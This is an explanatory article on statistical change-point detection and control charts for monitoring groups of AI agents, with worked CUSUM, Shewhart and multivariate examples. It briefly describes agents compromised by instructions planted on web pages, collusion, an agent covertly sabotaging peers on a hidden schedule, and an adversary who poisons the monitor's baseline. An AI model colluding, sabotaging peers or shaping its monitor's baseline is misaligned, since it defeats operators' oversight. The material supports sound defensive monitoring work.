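# Change-point detection and control charts for monitoring groups of AI agents

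## What does a monitor of interacting agents watch, and what counts as a change?

Change-point detection is the branch of statistics concerned with detecting, as data arrive, a change in the process that produces them. It began in factory quality control in the 1920s and 1930s. Walter Shewhart devised the first control chart, which plots a measurement over time and raises an alarm when a point falls outside set limits. In 1954, E. S. Page introduced a method that adds up evidence over many observations. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, trace this history and list current engineering uses, including power grids, weather stations and wireless networks. A more recent use is monitoring groups of AI agents, which are programs that act in a shared environment and affect one another. Their operator wants to know when their behaviour changes.

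### Agents and groups of agents

An agent is a program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions by a rule called its policy. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns its policy by trial and error. It receives a numerical reward after each action, and training adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of rewards over an episode, called the expected return. In the cooperative teams described in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026), all the agents act at every time step, each by its own policy, and all receive the same reward. The shared reward encourages coordination but doesn't show which agent's actions raised or lowered it.

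Language-model agents form the other kind of group. Each is a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, inside software that lets it call tools, keep a memory and work through many steps. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) models such a group as a set of agents with a shared memory and a shared registry of tools. But in some of the frameworks in use the agents converse, and in others they delegate tasks to one another. Nobody can write down the policy of such an agent as a formula. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) defines the agent by what can alter its behaviour, namely its context, tools, base model or environment.

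### What can be measured

A monitor needs a stream, which is a sequence of measurements with one entry per step, episode or round of questions. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) reduces each completed interaction with a language model (a prompt, a response and any feedback) to a score, and the detector works on the sequence of scores. No detector can find a change that doesn't affect the score, so the choice of measurement matters at least as much as the choice of method.

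A log of actions is the most direct record of what each agent did, but it doesn't show whether an action suited the situation. The frequency of each action also changes whenever the mix of situations changes.

Returns measure success, but they combine everything into one number. Gross and colleagues note that reward functions rarely capture every safety requirement, and that a low return doesn't show whether the agents' choices clash or one agent is playing badly. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) points out that an agent's expected return can also change because other agents have updated their policies, even if its own policy and the environment stay the same.

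For language-model agents, the operator can log tool calls, latencies, the number of tokens (word fragments) and the text of messages. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, built monitors on 43 to 60 such numbers per step and tested them on nine collections of real runs. The main monitor caught 48% to 100% of the runs in which an agent got stuck in a loop, but 0% to 20% of those in which a tool returned the wrong document. On a benchmark from another group, it flagged 51% of the runs with over-privileged actions and 4% of those with inaccurate information. Detecting a wrong figure in the right format requires an outside reference, because this kind of record doesn't show the error.

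Message text can reveal some problems that operational measurements miss. *LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2025) compared a detector that used operational measurements (durations, token counts and tool use) with one that used the text the models produced. When the researchers poisoned a database that the agents consulted, the operational detector was right about 52% of the time on a test set that was half normal, which is close to guessing, while the text detector was right 72% of the time. On hallucinations, where a model invents facts, the operational detector did better, with 76% compared to 72% for the text detector.

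An operator can ask agents the same test questions at intervals and compare the answers, instead of logging the agents at work. Bridgeford and Helm (2025), in *Detecting Perspective Shifts in Multi-agent Systems*, argue for this because an agent may be proprietary or use private tools, which leaves its answers as the only thing an outsider can count on seeing. Helm and colleagues asked groups of five agents 50 questions. They used software to turn each answer into a vector, which let them measure the distance between two agents' answers, or between one agent's answers in different rounds. The approach requires permission to question the agents, which an onlooker does not have. It covers only what the questions cover, and it will miss an agent that answers the test properly but misbehaves at work.

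### Joint behaviour

The joint behaviour of a group is the distribution of all the agents' measurements together, including how the measurements depend on one another. It can change even when each agent, taken alone, looks the same.

Suppose two robots meet repeatedly in a corridor, and each must pass on the east or west side. They take opposite sides based on which of them arrived first, and each arrives first half the time. Each robot's log therefore shows "east" in half the meetings. Now one robot loses the cue and picks a side at random. Both logs still show "east" half the time, so separate charts of these frequencies can't detect the change, yet the robots now collide in half their meetings. Only the relation between their choices has changed. Mutual information, which measures how much knowing one robot's choice reduces uncertainty about the other's, drops from one bit per meeting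 to zero. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) uses the same measure but looks for a rise, treating an increase in the largest mutual information between any two agents' actions as a sign of collusion.

Gross and colleagues use the term "coordination failure" only for cases like this, in which the agents' choices are incompatible even though each agent acts well by its own estimates. Solomon and colleagues complain that most tools for monitoring groups of language models examine each agent separately and so miss failures of the group as a whole.

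Monitoring all the agents' actions jointly is difficult because there are so many combinations. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of ten agents with five actions each, which have 5<sup>10</sup>, or 9,765,625, joint actions. No realistic log is long enough to estimate how often each one occurs. Practical monitors therefore summarize the group's behavior in a few numbers, and any such summary is less sensitive to some changes. Control charts for several streams differ mainly in which information they keep.

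### The detection problem

The detector receives a stream of observations X<sub>1</sub>, X<sub>2</sub>, and so on. They follow a distribution f<sub>0</sub> before an unknown time ν, called the change point, and a different distribution f<sub>1</sub> from ν onwards. For a group, each X<sub>n</sub> is a vector with entries from all the agents, and f<sub>0</sub> and f<sub>1</sub> are joint distributions. After each observation, the detector must either raise an alarm or wait, using only the data so far. T is the time of its first alarm.

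A stream that still follows f<sub>0</sub> is in control, which means only that the agents are behaving as before, whether or not they are behaving well. In practice the operator doesn't know f<sub>0</sub> and has to estimate it from a reference period, a stretch of data presumed normal. This estimate is the baseline. The presumption can be wrong. Helm and colleagues warn that an adversary already active in the reference period shapes the baseline that the monitor will use to judge later behaviour.

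Two quantities describe how well a detector does:

- The average run length, or ARL, is the mean number of observations before a false alarm when nothing has changed. In symbols it is E<sub>∞</sub>[T], where the subscript means that the change never comes.
- The detection delay is the number of observations from the change point to the first alarm after it. Its average, E<sub>ν</sub>[T − ν | T ≥ ν], leaves out the runs in which a false alarm came first.

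Lowering a detector's alarm threshold shortens the delay in catching a change but makes false alarms more likely. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a simulated stream whose mean shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation at observation 500, far too little to see by eye. The example uses CUSUM, a detector that adds up small deviations and raises an alarm when the sum passes a threshold. With the threshold at 2, the alarm came 60 observations after the change. A threshold of 1 would have caught the change much sooner, but it had already raised a false alarm at observation 112.

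Accuracy, the share of correct verdicts, is a poor measure of a monitor. If a fault occupies the last 10 steps of a 10,000-step stream, a monitor that never alarms is right 99.9% of the time but misses the fault. Accuracy also doesn't measure how quickly a monitor detects a fault. Delay alone is also a poor measure, because a monitor that alarms at every step has zero delay. Statisticians therefore fix the ARL at a level the operator can tolerate and compare delays at that level. For example, Halme and Koivunen use simulation to tune four detectors to an ARL of 1,000 before comparing how quickly they react.

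Even under this rule, no detector is best overall. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, explains that no procedure with a given ARL has the smallest expected delay for every possible change time. In 1971, Lorden addressed this by ranking detectors by their worst-case delay. A published delay therefore means little without its ARL and the kind of average used to calculate it.

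### The Shewhart chart

The oldest and simplest control chart raises an alarm whenever a single observation falls below μ − 3σ or above μ + 3σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the in-control stream. Helm and colleagues apply this rule to language-model agents by compressing the whole group's answers at each time point into one number and estimating μ and σ from a reference period.

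If the observations are independent and Gaussian, with μ and σ known, the false-alarm behaviour follows in two lines. A Gaussian variable exceeds its mean by more than three standard deviations with probability 0.00135 and falls short of it by as much with the same probability, so each observation triggers a false alarm with probability p = 0.0027. The wait for the first one has a geometric distribution, like the wait for a given number on a roulette wheel, and its mean is

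ARL = 1/p = 1/0.0027 ≈ 370.

Shewhart chose the figure of three by judgment rather than deriving it from a theorem. According to the online textbook chapter *Two Types of Errors When Using SPC*, he considered it a reasonable balance between searching for a cause needlessly and missing a real one.

Average run length (ARL) is measured in observations, so its practical meaning depends on the sampling rate. An ARL of 370 is about six hours at one measurement a minute, or a year at one a day. The ARL is also only a mean. If the waiting time is geometric with a mean of 370, half of first false alarms arrive within about 256 observations, and nearly a quarter within the first 100. *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2011) accepts the ARL as a full summary of false-alarm risk only where the waiting time is at least roughly geometric.

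The value 370 depends heavily on the assumptions. NIST's *What are Control Charts?*, a page of the US standards agency's statistics handbook, uses the example of a count that averages 0.8 per period and follows a Poisson distribution, as the number of tool errors per episode might. The chance of crossing the upper three-sigma limit is then 0.009, so the ARL falls to about 110. Dependence between successive observations also distorts the calculation, and Helm and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated agents do not produce independent readings.

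The chart detects large shifts quickly but small ones slowly. When the mean jumps by three standard deviations, half of all observations fall beyond the limit, so the alarm takes two observations on average. A table from the statistical-software maker JMP puts the average wait at 44 observations for a shift of one standard deviation and 155 for a shift of half a standard deviation. The chart tests each observation without using the evidence from earlier ones, a weakness that CUSUM was designed to fix.

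### Four causes of a change

An alarm means the stream probably no longer follows its baseline. In a group of agents, four different things can cause this.

The environment may have changed. Xie lists new kinds of prompts, a different user population and changes to the documents the model retrieves from. In the simulations of Helm and colleagues, the correct answers to 10 of the 50 questions change over time. The agents may also be learning, often as the operator intends. Reinforcement learners revise their policies, language-model agents store what others tell them, and each agent's learning changes the conditions the others face. A third possibility is a fault, such as a tool that returns garbled results, an agent caught in a loop or a model update with an unintended side effect. Finally, an agent may be compromised or misbehaving. Solomon and colleagues planted false instructions on web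 pages that agents visited, and Helm and colleagues had one agent begin answering its peers with a fixed phrase on a hidden schedule.

A detector that uses only the monitored stream cannot distinguish between causes that change the stream in the same way. If a harder task and an act of sabotage both lower the team's return by one standard deviation and leave its distribution otherwise unchanged, any detector will behave identically in the two cases, because its output depends only on the observations. Richer records help only partly. When Solomon and colleagues had a language model read the logs of suspicious runs and name the cause, it tended to label deliberate attacks as hallucinations, which would send the operator looking for a fault instead of an intruder.

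The right response to a change depends on its cause. A changed environment calls for a new baseline, a fault needs repair, a compromised agent has to be isolated, and welcome learning needs no intervention. Re-estimating the baseline after an attack would make the attacker's behaviour count as normal. To identify the cause, the operator therefore needs evidence from outside the monitored stream, such as a record of software updates or test questions whose correct answers never change.

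## How does CUSUM find a small lasting shift, and how fast can it be?

CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), Page's method, keeps a running total, so a series of slightly high readings can raise an alarm even if no single reading would. It takes about 10 observations on average to detect a shift of one standard deviation, compared with 44 for a Shewhart chart.

### From likelihood ratio to running total

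Suppose first that the operator knows both distributions, f<sub>0</sub> for normal behaviour and f<sub>1</sub> for behaviour after the change. The detector scores each observation by its log-likelihood ratio (all logarithms here are natural):

ℓ(X<sub>n</sub>) = log [ f<sub>1</sub>(X<sub>n</sub>) / f<sub>0</sub>(X<sub>n</sub>) ]

The score is positive if the reading is more probable under f<sub>1</sub> than under f<sub>0</sub>, and negative if it is less so. Its average is below zero before the change and above zero afterwards. The average after the change is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, D(f<sub>1</sub>‖f<sub>0</sub>), which measures in nats how much evidence of the change one reading supplies.

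A plain total of the scores drifts down while behaviour is normal and up once it has changed, but it makes a poor alarm. Say the score averages −0.5 before the change and +0.5 after it. After 1,000 normal observations the total stands near −500, and it needs another 1,000 just to get back to zero. Page's statistic is the height of the total above its lowest point so far:

S<sub>n</sub> = max(0, S<sub>n−1</sub> + ℓ(X<sub>n</sub>)), with S<sub>0</sub> = 0

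The detector raises an alarm as soon as S<sub>n</sub> reaches a threshold h. The sum resets to zero whenever it would turn negative, so a long period of good behaviour doesn't delay the detection of a later fault.

*Change Detection Algorithms*, a chapter of the 1993 textbook by Basseville and Nikiforov, derives the same rule in several ways. Page thought of it as a sequential test of "change" against "no change" that restarts after each "no change" result. Another derivation treats every past observation as a possible change point, adds up the scores from each one to the present, and keeps the largest total, which is again S<sub>n</sub>. The detector therefore covers every possible date for the change while storing a single number and doing one addition and one comparison per observation.

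### The Gaussian chart, worked by hand

Most CUSUM charts use the version for a Gaussian stream whose mean rises by δ standard deviations. If z<sub>n</sub> is the reading in standard deviations from the normal mean, the score works out as δ(z<sub>n</sub> − δ/2). Dividing by δ only rescales the threshold, and leaves

S<sub>n</sub><sup>+</sup> = max(0, S<sub>n−1</sub><sup>+</sup> + z<sub>n</sub> − k), with k = δ/2.

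The constant k, called the allowance, is halfway between the old mean and the new one, where the two bell curves cross and a reading is equally likely under either mean. A second sum, with −z<sub>n</sub> in place of z<sub>n</sub>, detects a fall in the mean. The two-sided chart raises an alarm when either sum reaches h.

A common setting is k = 0.5 and h = 5, where k = 0.5 suits a shift of one standard deviation. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, an online textbook chapter, applies this setting to simulated readings. The first seven are in control, and from the eighth on the mean is about 1.3 standard deviations higher. The upward sum, rounded to two decimals, is as follows.

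| n | z<sub>n</sub> | z<sub>n</sub> − 0.5 | S<sub>n</sub><sup>+</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.96 | −2.46 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.24 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 2.14 | 1.64 | 2.13 |
| 5 | −0.95 | −1.45 | 0.68 |
| 6 | −0.03 | −0.53 | 0.15 |
| 7 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| 8 | 1.95 | 1.45 | 1.60 |
| 9 | 1.89 | 1.39 | 2.99 |
| 10 | 1.86 | 1.36 | 4.35 |
| 11 | 1.14 | 0.64 | 4.99 |
| 12 | 1.43 | 0.93 | 5.92 (alarm) |

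The highest reading, 2.14, came before the change, and two ordinary readings cancelled most of its effect. CUSUM raised its alarm at the fifth reading after the change. No reading got near 3, so a Shewhart chart would never have raised an alarm.

The sum also gives a rough estimate of when the change happened. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, uses the observation just after the sum's last zero as the estimate. Here that is observation 2, which is six observations too early because the sum fell to 0.15 before the change but didn't reach zero.

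### False alarms and delay at this setting

An approximation by the statistician David Siegmund gives the ARL and the delay from one formula. In the form that Maghsoodloo (2013), in *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts*, uses for a one-sided chart, the mean wait for an alarm is

(e<sup>−2Δb</sup> + 2Δb − 1) / (2Δ²), with b = h + 1.166.

Δ is the average step of the sum, equal to the mean of z<sub>n</sub> minus k. The 1.166 accounts for the sum moving in jumps and usually landing beyond the threshold.

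When nothing has changed, Δ = −0.5 and b = 6.166, and the formula gives (476.3 − 6.2 − 1)/0.5, or about 938 observations. The false-alarm rates of the upward and downward sums add, so the two-sided chart has half that ARL, 469. After a rise of one standard deviation, Δ = +0.5, and the wait is (0.002 + 6.166 − 1)/0.5, or about 10.3 observations. These results are very close to the two-sided values of 465 and 10.4 that the textbook chapter computes numerically. The waits include the observation that triggers the alarm and start from a sum of zero, the least favourable value when the change comes.

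The three-sigma Shewhart chart has an ARL of 370, so it raises more false alarms than the CUSUM, yet it takes four times as long to detect the shift. Lowering h to about 4.8 would also reduce the CUSUM's ARL to 370, and its delay to 9.9.

CUSUM's advantage over the Shewhart chart depends on the size of the shift. In the textbook's figures, CUSUM takes 38 observations to catch a shift of half a standard deviation, while the Shewhart chart takes 155. At two standard deviations, CUSUM takes 4.0 and the Shewhart chart 6.3. At three, the Shewhart chart is faster, taking 2.0 against 2.6 for CUSUM. Bourazas explains this by treating the Shewhart chart as a CUSUM with k = 3 and a threshold of zero, which is tuned to a shift of six standard deviations. Operators often run both charts together to catch both an agent that gets slightly worse and one that breaks outright.

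Just after a repair, when the operator can't be sure it worked, it helps to start both sums at h/2 instead of zero. This cuts the delay for a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 observations to 6.35, while the ARL drops only from 465 to 430.

### What Lorden and Moustakides proved

Page found his rule by intuition, and proofs of its quality came later. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, judged a detector by its mean delay under the worst possible change time and the worst possible readings before the change. As the ARL grows without limit, the ratio of CUSUM's worst-case delay to the shortest achievable by any detector with the same ARL approaches one. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, proved that the rule is exactly optimal, even when the ARL is not large. Xie and colleagues point out that the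 exact result concerns a slightly altered CUSUM, in which the sum may go negative for one step before the reset. With any threshold above zero, both versions raise their alarms at the same time.

Both theorems assume that the observations are independent, that f<sub>0</sub> and f<sub>1</sub> are known exactly, and that the distribution changes from f<sub>0</sub> to f<sub>1</sub> at a single moment. Data from AI agents seldom meet these conditions, because successive readings are usually correlated and the operator has to estimate the baseline.

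Which detector is best also depends on how optimality is defined. *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* distinguishes four approaches to optimality, and Lorden's worst case belongs to just one of them. If the aim is to maximize the chance of an alarm at the very observation where the change occurs, the Shewhart chart is the best detector.

Although CUSUM is optimal, an EWMA chart, which plots an average that gives older observations less weight, can detect a shift about as quickly. In the textbook chapter, with both charts set to an ARL of 465, EWMA detects a shift of one standard deviation after 10.36 observations on average, against 10.38 for CUSUM. This doesn't contradict Moustakides, because the figures assume that both charts start from their neutral position. In the worst case, the EWMA has moved in the direction opposite the shift just before the change and has to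 come back first, whereas a CUSUM can never start below zero.

### What a longer ARL costs

If nothing has changed, the likelihood ratio from any given starting point has a probability of at most e<sup>−h</sup> of ever reaching e<sup>h</sup>. Raising the threshold by one therefore multiplies the ARL by about e, or 2.7. After a change, though, the sum climbs by D(f<sub>1</sub>‖f<sub>0</sub>) per observation on average, so the extra unit of threshold costs only 1/D observations. Together these give the first-order rate:

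delay ≈ log(ARL) / D(f<sub>1</sub>‖f<sub>0</sub>)

Xie and colleagues give the matching lower bound. As the ARL goes to infinity, no detector can do better than this rate, and CUSUM achieves it.

For a Gaussian shift of δ standard deviations, the divergence is δ²/2, which is 0.5 nats in the example. Dividing log(ARL), which is log 938 = 6.84, by 0.5 gives a predicted delay of 13.7 observations, but the true delay is about 10.3. The formula overestimates the delay because it uses log(ARL) as the height the sum must reach. The sum only has to reach the threshold of 5, which takes 10 observations at 0.5 per observation.

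A threshold this low is enough because e<sup>5</sup>, about 148, greatly understates the ARL. It leaves out the jumps past the threshold, which multiply the ARL by 3.2 in Siegmund's formula, and the time spent on failed climbs, which multiplies it by another 2. Together these factors raise 148 to about 950, close to the 938 of the full formula. The bound holds only in the limit, so a real detector can fall below it without contradicting the theorem.

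The table applies Siegmund's formula to one-sided charts and a shift of one standard deviation. The last column gives the delay of a one-sided Shewhart chart with the same ARL.

| ARL | CUSUM threshold h | CUSUM delay | log(ARL)/D | Shewhart delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.8 | 6.1 | 9.2 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 5.1 | 10.5 | 13.8 | 55 |
| 10,000 | 7.4 | 15.0 | 18.4 | 305 |
| 100,000 | 9.7 | 19.6 | 23.0 | about 1,830 |

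Each tenfold increase in the ARL adds log(10)/0.5, or 4.6 observations, to the CUSUM's delay, whatever the starting ARL. The same increase multiplies the Shewhart chart's delay by five or six. The error of the first-order rate levels off at about 3.4 observations, so it becomes a smaller share of the CUSUM's delay as the ARL grows.

This makes CUSUM well suited to large groups. Suppose an operator goes from one agent to a hundred, each with its own chart, and wants no more false alarms in total than before. Each chart then needs an ARL a hundred times longer, which adds 9.2 observations of delay.

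Small shifts still take a long time to detect. Halving δ divides the divergence by four, so the delay is about four times as long, and each tenfold increase in the ARL adds 18.4 observations to it instead of 4.6. An operator will therefore usually gain more from finding a measurement that separates normal from faulty behaviour more sharply than from adjusting the threshold.

### When the size of the shift is unknown

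Operators have to guess the size of the shift when they set the allowance k, because they rarely know how large a fault will be. *Change Detection Algorithms* suggests using the smallest shift worth detecting, the most likely shift, or the one that would do the most harm if missed. The chart is optimal only for the size they choose.

Overestimating the shift does more harm than underestimating it. If the mean rises by a quarter of a standard deviation on the chart with k = 0.5 and h = 5, each reading adds 0.25 on average but the allowance subtracts 0.5. The sum therefore still drifts downward after the change, and only a chance run of high readings can trigger the alarm. By Siegmund's formula, the alarm takes 142 observations on average, compared with 82 for a chart with the right allowance and the same in-control ARL.

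The operator also can no longer make false alarms much rarer with only a small increase in delay. Raising the ARL from 1,000 to 10,000 lengthens the wait to detect this small shift from 147 observations to 524. The same problem arises for any shift smaller than k, which is half the size of the shift the operator designed the chart to detect.

Underestimating the size of the shift delays detection less than overestimating it. The chart tuned to a quarter of a standard deviation detects a shift of a full standard deviation in about 15 observations, compared with 10.3 for the chart tuned to a full standard deviation.

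The guess may also be wrong about the kind of change. In an example from Bourazas, an upward chart with k = 0.5 and an ARL of 200 raises an alarm after about 15 observations when the standard deviation doubles but the mean does not change. An operator who saw that alarm might look for a rise in the mean and find none.

A more thorough remedy is the generalized likelihood ratio, or GLR. It estimates the size of the shift from the data, separately for each possible change point j, and keeps the best combination. For a Gaussian mean the statistic is

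G<sub>n</sub> = max over j ≤ n of (z<sub>j</sub> + … + z<sub>n</sub>)² / [2(n − j + 1)].

For the twelve readings in the worked example, it reaches its maximum, 6.84, at j = 8, which is the true change point. The CUSUM's last zero was six observations off. The estimated shift is the mean of the last five readings, 1.65 standard deviations, somewhat above the true shift of 1.3.

The GLR's drawback is computation. It has no simple recursion, so the detector must go back over past readings at every step. In practice, operators limit the search to a recent window. A related method, the weighted CUSUM, averages the likelihood ratio over a range of plausible shifts instead of picking the best one. It has no exact recursion either.

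Running several CUSUMs in parallel, each with its own allowance, avoids this problem. At worst their false-alarm rates add up, so an operator with two charts doubles the ARL of each to keep the overall rate from rising. For a shift of one standard deviation, doubling the ARL adds only log(2)/0.5, or about 1.4 observations, to the detection delay. A pair of charts tuned to shifts of a quarter and one full standard deviation, with a joint ARL of roughly 938 or more, would detect these shifts in at most about 101 and 12 observations. The single chart with k = 0.5 takes 142 and 10.

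### How soon can a monitor notice a hallucination?

The delay formula applies to any stream, including the text a language model is writing. Xie proposes monitoring a model's hallucination rate for shifts from one query to the next. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, treats the first hallucinated token within a single answer as the change point.

Itkin uses 2,700 answers in which human annotators marked the hallucinated passages, and 943 of the answers contain at least one. For each token, the monitor receives 33 numbers, including the probability the model assigned to the token and measures of whether the text contradicts its source. He estimates the divergence between faithful and hallucinated tokens at 3.5 nats. At an ARL of 100 tokens, the first-order rate gives a delay of log(100)/3.5, or about 1.3 tokens.

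Actual detectors are far slower than this. Itkin set each one to an ARL of 100 and measured how many tokens passed between the onset and the alarm.

- A CUSUM that modelled the 33 numbers as independent Gaussians took about 41 tokens.
- A linear classifier that judged each token separately took 30.8 and caught 31% of the onsets.
- A nonlinear classifier, also judging token by token, took 17.9 and caught 40%.
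- A CUSUM whose scores came from a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from earlier tokens, took 11.5 but caught only 24%.

These delays cover only the hallucinations that a detector caught, so a detector that catches only the easy cases looks faster than it is. When Itkin counted each miss as a delay equal to the number of tokens left in the answer, the average delay rose to between 56 and 66 tokens. Most of the learned CUSUM's 19.3-token lead over the linear classifier comes from scoring single tokens better, and 4.5 tokens of it come from adding up evidence over time.

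Itkin then asks why the best detector is nine times slower than the bound. He proves that a CUSUM run on any score other than the true log-likelihood ratio follows the same formula, but with a smaller number in place of the divergence. For the network's score, that number is 0.78 nats per token instead of 3.5, which raises the predicted delay to 5.9 tokens. Multiplying the score by a constant doesn't change the delay, so recalibrating the network's confidence can't shorten it.

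The remaining factor of two arises where the formula no longer applies, because the formula assumes independent scores. The network's successive scores are strongly correlated, and the alarms come before that correlation fades.

Such a sum also misses much of the 3.5 nats, because hallucinated tokens differ from faithful ones mainly in how widely the 33 numbers spread. The difference in the numbers' means is worth only 0.40 nats. A GLR detector applied to 64 numbers from inside the network didn't help either. It took 18.1 tokens, since estimating a shift in 64 dimensions at once adds noise and forces the threshold up.

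The figure of 1.3 tokens is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. It comes from a formula for very long ARLs, applied here to an ARL of 100, and the calculation assumes that the 33 numbers are independent of one another and from token to token. A different estimate of the divergence gives 1.6 tokens.

An ARL of 100 is also far too short for practical use. The answers average about 120 tokens, so a monitor at this setting raises roughly one false alarm in every answer without a hallucination. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms, but the detectors already miss most of the onsets at this lenient one.

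## How can a chart detect a change in the relations between agents?

A separate chart for each agent can't detect a change that leaves every agent's own measurements looking normal, as with the two robots in the corridor. A multivariate control chart treats all the measurements from one step as a single vector and compares it with how they normally vary together. *Multivariate Statistical Process Control Charts* (Bersimis, Psarakis and Panaretos, 2006) traces the idea to Harold Hotelling, who applied it to bombsights in 1947.

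### One distance for the whole group

Suppose one language-model agent writes reports and another reviews them. Each round, the monitor counts each agent's tool calls and standardises the counts to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The two counts have a correlation of 0.9 because busy rounds raise both.

In one round the writer is at 1.5 and the reviewer is at −1.5. Neither is near a three-sigma limit. But when the writer is at 1.5, the reviewer normally averages 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35, with a standard deviation of only √(1 − 0.9²) = 0.44. The reviewer is therefore about 6.5 standard deviations below that average, perhaps because it has stopped checking the reports.

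The Mahalanobis distance captures this. It is the distance of a vector x from its mean μ, scaled by the covariance matrix Σ, which holds the variance of each measurement and the covariance of each pair. Its square is

T² = (x − μ)′ Σ<sup>−1</sup> (x − μ),

where the prime turns a column into a row. On a control chart this squared distance goes by the name of Hotelling's T-squared. For two standardised measurements with correlation ρ, it becomes

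T² = (z<sub>1</sub>² − 2ρz<sub>1</sub>z<sub>2</sub> + z<sub>2</sub>²) / (1 − ρ²).

The pair (1.5, −1.5) gives (2.25 + 4.05 + 2.25)/0.19 = 45. The pair (1.5, 1.5), a busy round for both agents, gives 0.45/0.19 = 2.4.

If the measurements are Gaussian and μ and Σ are known, T² follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom per measurement. For two measurements, a limit of 11.8 gives a false-alarm probability of 0.0027 per observation and so an ARL of 370, the same as a single Shewhart chart. Two separate three-sigma charts would raise more false alarms, and the textbook chapter *Multivariate Control Charts* notes that this problem grows with the number of charts. The round with the idle reviewer is far above the limit, and the busy round is far below it.

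How fast T² detects a shift in the means depends on the shift's size, measured as its Mahalanobis distance from zero. This size depends heavily on the shift's direction. If the writer's mean rises by one standard deviation and the reviewer's stays put, the size is 2.3. If both rise by one standard deviation, it is only 1.03, because the two often rise together. If one rises and the other falls by that amount, it is 4.5. A change in just one measurement is therefore easier to detect when the two normally move together.

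An alarm from T² doesn't show which agent is responsible, but splitting the statistic helps. Of the T² value of 45, the writer's count alone contributes 1.5² = 2.25, and the reviewer's count given the writer's contributes the other 42.75. Starting with the reviewer's count gives the same split with the roles reversed. Neither count is unusual by itself, so the operator should look at what passes between the two agents.

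### Adding memory

The T² chart uses only the latest observation, so like the Shewhart chart it is slow to detect small shifts. Two charts extend it to use past observations as well, one based on the EWMA and the other on CUSUM.

An EWMA is a running average that moves a fraction r of the way towards each new reading:

Z<sub>n</sub> = rX<sub>n</sub> + (1 − r)Z<sub>n−1</sub>

With r = 0.1, the newest reading has a weight of 0.1, the one before it 0.09, the one before that 0.081, and so on. Averaging reduces the noise, so in the long run the standard deviation of Z is √(r/(2 − r)) times that of one reading, or 0.23 times for r = 0.1. A lasting shift of one standard deviation in the readings eventually moves Z by more than four of Z's standard deviations.

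*A Multivariate Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Chart* (Lowry, Woodall and colleagues, 1992) applies the same recursion to vectors. Its chart, the MEWMA, computes T² for the average Z<sub>n</sub> instead of the raw observation, with Σ multiplied by r/(2 − r). When r = 1, the MEWMA is the same as Hotelling's chart.

Knoth (2018), in *The Steady-State Behavior of Multivariate Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts*, calculated how long both charts take to raise an alarm. The table shows the mean number of observations this takes when every chart has an in-control ARL of 200 and r = 0.1, and the average starts at its normal value.

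| Measurements | Hotelling, shift of size 1 | MEWMA, size 0.5 | MEWMA, size 1 | MEWMA, size 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.9 | 28.0 | 10.1 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 52.4 | 31.9 | 11.2 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 61.0 | 35.1 | 12.2 | 5.2 |
| 10 | 92.5 | 48.5 | 15.9 | 6.6 |

The MEWMA catches a shift of size 1 about four times sooner than Hotelling's chart with two measurements and about six times sooner with ten. Its advantage disappears at a shift size of about 2.5 with two measurements and about 3 with ten. The table also shows that uninformative measurements slow detection. Going from two to ten measurements without making the shift any larger adds almost six observations to the MEWMA's delay.

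The average may also have drifted in the direction opposite the shift when the change comes. For a shift of size 1, the worst starting point lengthens the wait to 12.7 observations when each has two measurements and 20.4 when each has ten, even with the best r for that case. Lowry and colleagues therefore advise also running a Hotelling chart, which uses only the latest observation and so is not delayed by earlier ones.

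The other chart extends CUSUM. If the operator knew which way the means would shift, an ordinary CUSUM on a weighted sum of the measurements would do. For a rise in the writer's count alone, the right combination is z<sub>1</sub> − 0.9z<sub>2</sub>, the writer's count minus what the reviewer's count predicts. When the direction is unknown, there is no obvious way to subtract the allowance k, because a vector can point anywhere. In 1988 R. B. Crosier solved this by shortening the vector. Each step takes three operations:

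1. Add the new observation, measured from its normal mean, to the running vector S<sub>n−1</sub>, and compute the Mahalanobis length C<sub>n</sub> of the result.
2. If C<sub>n</sub> is at most k, reset the vector to zero. Otherwise multiply it by (1 − k/C<sub>n</sub>), which makes it shorter by k but keeps its direction.
3. Raise an alarm if the length of the new vector S<sub>n</sub> exceeds the threshold h.

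For two uncorrelated measurements, a running vector of (2, 1) and a new observation of (1, 1) add up to (3, 2), which has length 3.61. With k = 0.5, the chart shortens this sum to (2.58, 1.72), which has length 3.11. Deviations in a consistent direction build up, while those in random directions mostly cancel. *The Performance of Multivariate Quality-Control Charts for Autocorrelated Bivariate Data* (Wu, 2006) gives Crosier's threshold for this setting as 5.485, for an ARL of 200.

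The MEWMA and MCUSUM charts detect shifts about equally fast. *A Comparison on the MRL Performances of Optimal MEWMA and Optimal MCUSUM* (Khoo, Teh and colleagues, 2011) simulated both with two measurements, tuned each to the same size of shift and set the median time to a false alarm at 370. It used medians because the waiting times are very skewed. For a shift of size 0.5, both charts had a median delay of 30 observations. For size 1, the median delay was 11 for the MEWMA and 10 for the MCUSUM.

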